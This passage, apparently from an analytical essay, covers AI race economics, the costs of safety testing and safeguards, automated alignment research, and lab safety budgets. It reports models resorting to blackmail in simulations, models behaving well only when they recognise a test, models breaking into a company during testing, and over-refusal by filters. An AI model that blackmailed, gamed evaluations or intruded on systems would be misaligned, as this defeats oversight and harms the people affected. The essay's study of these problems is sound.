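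Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the effects of not knowing a rival's progress. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Small leads probably don't decide today's market for AI models, since customers can choose among several, and this favours openness about progress for now.

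### More competitors and more resources

In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues model, extra teams make a disaster more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. This result may not hold if new firms add resources to the pool.

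Beyond a critical number of firms, winning has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. The two-developer example gives the same result when the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000. Racing fast against a fast rival is worth −55, while dropping out as the rival continues at full speed is worth −100.

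But a rival left alone would have no reason to hurry. It would expect 78 from being careful and −10 from going fast, so it would be careful, and the developer that left would expect a loss of only 20. Racing at a loss therefore makes sense only if leaving wouldn't slow the others down. With many firms it probably wouldn't, since those that remain would still be competing with one another.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, more resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Firms plausibly do this to protect a valuable prize they expect they could win. Limits on compute in a concentrated market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

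### Racing and pacing over time

In most of the models above, developers choose once, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a constant speed g, which is below the maximum and doesn't depend on what the firms do. If the leading firm gets ahead of that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

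A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. When the risk per year of running ahead is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent safe pace;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 82 per cent and cuts its rival's by a third. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 10 and 30 per cent a year. The firms race whenever the risk is below 10 per cent a year, although each year of racing could end their business.

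The LEAP experts' estimate of AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.07 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's risk is a different quantity, because it applies only when capability has outrun safety. Still, the experts' estimate is more than a hundred times smaller than the model's lower cutoff, and even if safety advanced at 99 per cent of the maximum speed, that cutoff would be 0.2 per cent. At risks this low, concern for their own profits would not slow firms down. Society would lose far more than two firms' profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted those wider losses.

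In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and races permanently if the other abandons it. This works only if each firm notices soon enough that the other has sped up. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, firms facing a 12 per cent risk can sustain the safe pace only if new capabilities become visible within about six months. At a risk of 20 per cent, they can sustain it with a lag of nearly three years.

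Openness therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can use what they know about rivals to detect cheating. This reason is missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader chooses once and uses that knowledge to decide how much safety to give up.

### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played companies in a technology race. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything to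 a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

These maximums changed the incentives a great deal. Two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Yet among the 338 players in the main analysis, the shares of Unsafe choices at these three maximums were 64, 56 and 56 per cent, respectively.

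Players were no safer at 90 than at 60 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would be. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

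The paper's title refers to a later, exploratory finding that players took more risks when they fell behind. The evidence for this is thin, since the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The evidence that players responded to each other is clearer. In the main analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent made one, though the effect was weaker in the analysis planned in advance.

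Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced which strategies players copied, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. This change resembles the move from dilemma to trust in the two-developer example, but the version of the simulation that best fitted the real players included much more random behaviour.

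The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how company boards would act. The setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment can't test whether people ignore a loss that everyone shares. Still, it is weak evidence against the hope that increasing a developer's own loss will reliably make it more cautious.

### Ways to coordinate

Sharing the prize weakens the motive to rush. In the two-developer example, with the loss back at 100, if the winner must give the loser at least 35 per cent of the prize, neither developer gains by rushing while the other is cautious. Above 48 per cent, mutual haste is no longer stable. Tan proposes sharing the prize through windfall clauses, under which a winner gives up part of an exceptional profit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge or run joint projects, which works in the same way by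 lowering e.

A public commitment to be careful can also help if the rival then prefers to be careful. When the loss is 1,000, the rival gets 29 by being careful and −11 by rushing, so it chooses to be careful, and the commitment raises each developer's payoff from −55 to 29. When the loss is 100, the rival rushes, and the payoff of the developer that made the commitment falls from 35 to 0.6. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment can slow rivals and leave every firm better off, but a company that misjudges its rival's incentives would lose heavily by making one.

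A leader can also offer technology in return for restraint. *IAEA Solution* (2022) presents a model in which such a bargain can hold even when nobody can verify compliance, and sometimes when a cash payment would fail. Whether the bargain holds depends on how far ahead the leader is, and in some conditions the lead must be neither too small nor too large.

If a rule binds every developer, rivals don't need to trust each other. If a regulator could make both developers careful, each would go from 35 to 47. Bueno de Mesquita suggested in June 2026 that firms may support regulation for this reason, and AI executives could have had the same motive when they called for a slower pace that September. Fudenberg and Koh mention the opposing worry that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. The same rule could both make developers careful and protect incumbents.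 A government could also run its own cautious AI project, which encourages private firms to slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

### Does safety have to cost speed?

Nearly all these results assume that a careful developer is slower. The assumption is strong in the two-developer example, where a fast developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. If that probability is instead w, and the loss is still 100, going fast against a careful rival yields 82w − 2, which is less than the 47 from mutual caution when w is below about 60 per cent. When w is below about 57.5 per cent, care is the better choice even against a fast rival, so there is no dilemma.

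Reducing the time that safety work takes is therefore a powerful remedy. For care to be a developer's better choice whatever its rival does, the loss from a disaster would have to rise 44-fold. Cutting the fast developer's chance of winning from 90 to 57 per cent would have the same effect without trust, treaties or lawsuits. Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams in their model choose more safety when skimping on it gains them little, and they suggest directing research towards approaches for which this is true.

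Customers may also pay more for a reliable product, as Wilson argued from aviation and food. In the example, a careful winner's prize would have to be worth about 151, roughly 1.5 times a fast winner's, for mutual caution to be stable. It would have to be worth about 451 to end mutual haste, because a careful developer seldom wins against a fast rival. A premium for reliability is therefore much more useful before a race starts than during one. It also rewards only the safety that customers can notice, such as fewer errors or leaks, and they can't easily notice a lower risk of a disaster that has never happened.

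Safety and speed can be complements in another sense, when more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a race model by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and research progress are complements. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is strong chooses more safety. A comfortable lead may therefore make a company more careful.

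Some safety research also directly improves capability, which Gan calls a spillover. Developers would do much of this research anyway, but it may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. A developer that does safety work with compute that would otherwise serve customers, as in Gan's single-lab model, gives up revenue instead of speed. A company competing for a long-term reward may accept that loss more easily than one that needs this year's income to fund its next AI model.

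## Measured costs and effects of safety measures

In the two-developer race, taking care became the better choice once the delay it caused was small enough. Whether real safety work meets that condition is partly an empirical question. Researchers have recorded how much money and compute some safety measures use, how often they make models wrongly refuse requests, and how much a few of them change a model's behaviour in tests.

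### Testing before release

Wilson (2024) roughly estimated the cost of a set of pre-release tests at $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of Gemini's estimated training cost. A developer needs staff to design the tests and interpret the results, and it has to test again when it changes the model. It may also have to fix problems the tests find and delay the release.

In a 2026 budget for government testing, the think tank IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $235,000 would cover one employee for about eight months, with nothing left for other expenses.

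IFP drew up that budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government and had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year. Staff to develop evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and staff to run the evaluations and follow AI developments would cost $13.7 million. With a proportionate share of compute, contractors and support staff, the two groups would cost about $62 million. If CAISI tested 20 models a year (an invented number), this would cost $3.1 million a model, 13 times Wilson's figure.

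The $3.1 million figure overstates the cost of testing one model, because the $62 million also pays for standards and for tracking foreign AI. Even this overestimate is only 1.6 per cent of Gemini's estimated training cost. Wilson's figure looks too low for thorough testing, but she was right that tests cost little compared with training.

Thorough tests are expensive partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more compute. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that evaluating them properly might cost millions of dollars a year, and found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. At those rates, a dangerous result that takes $10,000 of compute to get from a model today may take between $11 and $1,100 next year. Testers who can't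 afford the $10,000 run could therefore miss a capability that will soon be within many people's budgets.

Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Five flaws at the lower price would cost more than Wilson's whole set of tests. Testers also need secure facilities, since OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. Axios reports that many frontier models have already outgrown the existing cyber tests, so IFP's expectation that a good evaluation will last many years before it needs a major update seems optimistic.

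Time is probably scarcer than money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a usage-limited connection that they share with other testers. This is understandable, because if postponing a model costs its developer $0.8 billion a month, as in the earlier Anthropic example, another week of testing costs about $190 million, some 60 times the price of the tests. Testing during training would avoid part of that delay. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another evaluation company, recommends it for a different reason: a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release.

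Like Wilson, IFP doesn't estimate how much harm the tests would prevent, so its budget gives no cost per unit of risk removed.

### Running a safeguard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that filter out requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model it protected. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.

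Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an older system with three newer ones.

| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier for everything, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
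| Probe for everything, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Using the larger classifier only for suspicious cases saved a lot of compute. In the third system, the small classifier passed on only about 10 per cent of traffic, but it still accounted for 77 per cent of the compute because it read everything. The last system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

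If Anthropic's older filter adds 23.7 per cent to the compute bill, the last system in its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds 3.5 per cent of that, or 0.8 per cent, which agrees with the paper's figure of roughly 1 per cent. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on compute for its customers, the filter's cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. Anthropic's testers also found the last system the hardest to defeat, so the saving didn't come from weaker protection.

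The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent came from a small sample and could be due to chance. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent was measured over a month of real traffic and includes any requests the filter was right to refuse, so the rate of wrong refusals can't be higher than that.

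Cheaper technology doesn't guarantee a lower safety tax, because a developer can choose a more cautious setting. For Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic set its filters to block many more requests that were probably harmless so that it could be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the filters affect under 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 per cent. Affected users get an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, so they lose less. The compute figures leave out the work of tuning such filters, which Anthropic says takes time and repeated attempts.

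### Training against known failures

The cost of alignment research is harder to estimate than that of a filter, but one study has measured its effect on a range of failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, making up facts and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

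For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test questions. The score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

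(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that goes from 40 to 88 per cent honest answers closes 80 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no gain, so the agents had to improve on every test.

The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw, and the methods the researchers checked further still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best proposals from 28 human safety researchers on the seven faults the humans worked on, but the comparison is uneven because the humans had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly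 150 attempts.

The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later paper's narrower title fits the evidence better, because success on one test didn't always carry over to others. Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input. The agents' method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2 per cent on a related test and made the model worse on another.

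The methods also reduced deception less outside the benchmarks. On the benchmarks, the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result from 1 (safe) to 10. The best method lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28 per cent of the way to 1, and a method from the middle of the ranking did just as well. In the audit for hidden instructions, the score fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

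All ten reported correction methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for half of the faults. The researchers had meant to exclude methods that damaged a model's abilities, but their samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the best method that the agents found and the researchers accepted scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure. The researchers rejected another that scored 48.0 because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

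### The price of a measured improvement

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, which adds $300 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour and brings the total to $1,260. The improvement on deception was 82 percentage points, which works out at about $15 a point. The Petri audit showed only 28 per cent of the gap closed, which works out at about $45 a point. Neither figure includes the cost of running the tests, monitoring the agents or paying the people who designed the study.

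Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000.

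| Experiment | Spending | Measured gain | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, deception benchmarks | About $1,260, partly assumed | 82 points | $15 |
| Chen and colleagues, deception audit | About $1,260, partly assumed | 28 points | $45 |
| Anthropic, weak model training a stronger one | $18,000 | 74 points | $240 |
| Anthropic, same approach on Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | No significant gain | Unknown |

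The points measure different things, so $15 isn't necessarily better value than $240. The last row matters most to a developer because Claude Sonnet 4 was a commercial model. Its result shows that a low price in a small experiment may not hold for a real product. But Anthropic tried only one method on the model and used a simple scoring system, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

A later trial on a commercial model was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, measured by the number of training examples. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the agent was working directly to improve its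 score on the audit, which covered only ten faults. Anthropic doesn't give the cost in dollars.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that most AI companies publish test results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. As a result, outsiders can't calculate how much most safeguards help.

### When a model recognises the test

One of the largest improvements on record is in how often Anthropic's models resort to blackmail in simulated situations where they have the chance. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test. Anthropic credits training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, better examples of good answers and more varied training environments.

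The fall from 96 per cent to zero is between models that differ in many ways, so this training may not explain all of it. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 further training in experiments that provide better evidence of cause and effect. It reports that all three kinds of training helped to reduce bad behaviour in scenarios unlike those used in training.

A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are increasingly learning to do this. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see a failure rate of 1 per cent. Training that made the model better at spotting tests would look like a safety improvement, although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

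Anthropic could rule out one version of this problem because Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished their initial training before it published the blackmail test, so they couldn't have learned about the test there. But a model might notice that a situation is artificial without having read about it. In runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more signs of knowing it was in a test. This check works only if the model reveals its suspicion in the conversation.

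A model that passes n independent trials without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After a thousand clean trials, the rate could be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million such situations. Success on one test is also weak evidence that a model is safe in other respects. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found new kinds of concerning behaviour.

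### From a test result to the risk of catastrophe

The expected-value case depends on Δp, the fall in the probability of a catastrophe. A test measures something else, the proportion r by which a safety measure reduces one kind of failure. The two are related roughly as follows:

Δp = p × s × t × r

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, and s is the share of that probability due to this kind of failure. The last unknown, t, is the fraction of the improvement that carries over from the test to situations where a catastrophe could start.

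Suppose a measure cuts test failures by 90 per cent, the initial risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| Share of the risk from this failure (s) | Improvement that carries over (t) | Fall in risk (Δp) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 points | $90 billion |
| 10% | 30% | 0.027 points | $2.7 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0009 points | $90 million |
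| Any | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The same test result is compatible with every row. The experiments give some idea of t, but only from one test to another. On deception, the audit showed about a third as much improvement as the benchmarks, and the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain. There is no comparable evidence for s. A model that lies in a short conversation may or may not have the same fault as one that would hide a plan to escape human control.

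The value of t could even be negative. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe, and might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The formula also assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of failures. That is roughly right if even one catastrophic failure is unlikely. If the world would otherwise suffer an average of ten catastrophic failures, preventing 90 per cent of them still leaves an average of one, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

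These gaps matter less for cheap measures. With the numbers in the table, a $10 million measure is worth its cost if s × t is at least 1 in 9,000. A good test result doesn't prove that s × t is that high, but unlike a low price, it does show that the measure changes how the model behaves. A $10 billion programme would need s × t to be at least 1 in 9, and no experiment so far comes close to establishing that.

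## Company accounts: safety budgets and revenue from new models

The size of the safety programme a developer could afford depends on its current spending and what its products earn. Anthropic is the easiest company to check because it was the first business devoted to frontier AI to open its accounts. It published them on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus, which companies must issue before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and spending of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure.

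Investors learned much less about safety from Anthropic's IPO filing. In a September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but did not say how much it spent (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the public version, the company offers no assurance that its efforts to reduce AI's risks will succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

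### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The closest thing to a safety budget comes from a blog post that Anthropic published in September. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, safety work took 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development (R&D) and 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven R&D. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, it used at most half of the R&D compute, because 12 per cent of half is 6 per cent of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety work took 4 per cent of the remaining R&D compute.

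Converting the 6 per cent into money requires knowing what share of the compute bill goes on R&D. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that share for the first half of 2026.

| Use of compute | First half of 2026 | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
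| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |

Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million, or $710 million a year. That is 4 per cent of the company's total compute spending and a little over 2 per cent of its revenue. I would trust only the order of magnitude, because the sample week came just after the period in the accounts, the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may not be research, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

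Anthropic seems to be near the starting point of the lab in Gan's model, which devoted 5 per cent of its compute to safety research. Gan also thought Anthropic's accounts showed capability research using more than 64 per cent of compute, his threshold for taking extra safety compute from capability research rather than from customers. Subtracting safety's share from the estimate above leaves about 62 per cent for capability research. That estimate is a minimum, so the true figure could be above or below 64 per cent.

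A single week is also a poor sample, because training runs start and stop. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute and everything else uses 94. If a run that uses 40 units stops, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 per cent, although nobody has done more safety work. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month in 2026, and a delay like that can raise the share in the same way.

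### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A new "superalignment" team would lead the work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge and that its executives turned down the team's requests for compute, which held back its more ambitious ideas. The report relies on unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly when he resigned that the team had been "sailing against the wind".

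OpenAI also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company, and that about 16 remained in August 2024. He described people giving up one by one as the company turned towards products. These figures are one person's count and depend on which jobs he regarded as safety work.

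Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later restated the 20 per cent commitment as money for safety efforts across the whole company. A company can meet that version far more easily, because it can count filters, monitoring and product testing that it would have paid for anyway.

Even the original pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and developers' compute has grown quickly since. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for safety in each of four years while its total capacity doubled annually, safety's share would have fallen from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth. The share would have averaged 5.3 per cent overall, slightly less than Anthropic reports for its week in July.

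More recent figures for OpenAI measure other things. MIT Technology Review has reported a shift of 5 to 10 per cent of the company's compute towards safety, but not the total share that safety receives. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will absorb the cost of monitoring rather than charge customers for it. This 20 per cent is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Monitoring is a cost of running models, and it can rise steeply while the research budget stays the same.

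Some safety measures use hardly any compute. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Astra-class models lost 59.2 per cent of their chips in the following week, while other models gained 17.2 per cent and took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction may have greatly delayed OpenAI's work on its best model, but it would add almost nothing to a total of the compute spent on safety.

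### Why the shares can't be ranked

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a much higher share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. The percentages refer to different totals, so this proposal can't be compared directly with what OpenAI promised or what Anthropic delivers.

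| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Whatever Anthropic classes as safety work | R&D compute in one week of July 2026 |
| Anthropic, 12% | The same | Compute for AI-driven R&D in that week |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Control of highly capable AI, later safety across the company | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Bengio and colleagues, a third | Safety and ethical use | The whole R&D budget, including staff |

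Work that makes a model more reliable is harder to classify than work on new capabilities. A lab might put 6 per cent of its R&D into research with no commercial use, 14 per cent into making its model more reliable and better at following instructions, and 80 per cent into new capabilities. It could honestly report a safety share of 6 or 20 per cent, depending on whether it counted the reliability work. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic expects "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. If Anthropic is right, some of its safety work pays for itself.

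Anthropic's account of its strategy further widens what could count as safety spending. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the company argues in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. This may be true of some research, because an experiment on a weak model may not show how a strong one behaves. The argument would also let a company describe nearly any training run as a contribution to safety. The share of a budget spent on safety means little unless outsiders can see what the company included.

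Outsiders can count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds what its author calls a "very robust downwards trend" in the safety share of Anthropic's output, and the author concludes that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from 2023. The essay also offers a more innocent explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code now publish more. The safety share could then fall even if safety researchers published as much as ever. Publication counts also miss work that a company keeps private, including some of its security work, so they can help check the company's claims but can't replace a budget.

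On the estimates above, giving safety a third of Anthropic's R&D compute in the first half of 2026 would have taken about $2 billion, between five and six times what safety seems to have received. Taking the difference from other R&D would have cut the compute for that work by 29 per cent. Reaching a third without cutting other R&D would have required about $2.4 billion of extra compute, roughly what Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers.

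### What new models earn

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. It also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar ones.

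Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best proprietary ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells one of its models at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 per cent in September. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay a large premium for the best model available, and a developer that releases four months late may lose most of that premium.

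The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure the cost of delay, because older models would otherwise have earned much of the revenue from new ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so newer models brought in at least $4.5 billion a month if the figure refers to that quarter. But if one of them had come out a month late, most of its customers would have kept paying for the model it replaced.

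Growth is a better guide to the cost of a delay. Revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which is about 13 per cent a month. A company that falls a month behind on that path earns about $0.65 billion, or 12 per cent, less in each month it stays behind. If the next release puts it back on schedule, the delay costs $0.65 billion. If every later release is also a month late, the loss recurs every month and comes to nearly $8 billion over a year, even if revenue stops growing.

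A one-month delay could cost Anthropic about as much as a year of safety compute, which supports the usual reply to people who say that safety is cheap. The estimate is probably too high for one late model, because it attributes all the company's growth to new releases, and some of that growth must come from extra computing capacity and more salespeople.

Excess demand is another reason to expect a smaller loss. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, Tom's Hardware reports. A company in that position can keep its chips busy with the old model while it tests the new one. It still loses the higher price it could charge for a better model, and perhaps some efficiency. The loss would grow if so many customers left that demand no longer exceeded supply.

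Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens to a developer that falls behind. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 145 to 45 per cent, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to models that compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. The slowdown disappointed investors and contributed to a lower valuation before the listing, but revenue still rose by about $5 billion, and Anthropic was far from losing the market. These figures don't isolate the effect of being behind, because growth of 145 per cent a quarter was bound to slow at some point and customers also disliked Anthropic's data-retention rules.

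Releasing models faster can reduce safety in ways that neither safety budgets nor revenue figures show. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If releases speed up and the safety budget stays the same, the company has less to spend on each model. For example, a company that spends $60 million a month on safety work would have $120 million for each model if it released one every two months. If it released one every month, it would have $60 million for each and less time to use it.

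### The sales that safety displaces

Because compute is scarce, its price understates what safety work costs Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve paying customers brought in $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, the $356 million of compute that safety research seems to have used could have earned about $2.4 billion. This is an upper limit, since extra customers would probably have paid less than existing ones, and Anthropic would have owed part of the money to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Capability research used about sixteen times as much compute, so by the same reasoning it accounts for most of the forgone revenue.

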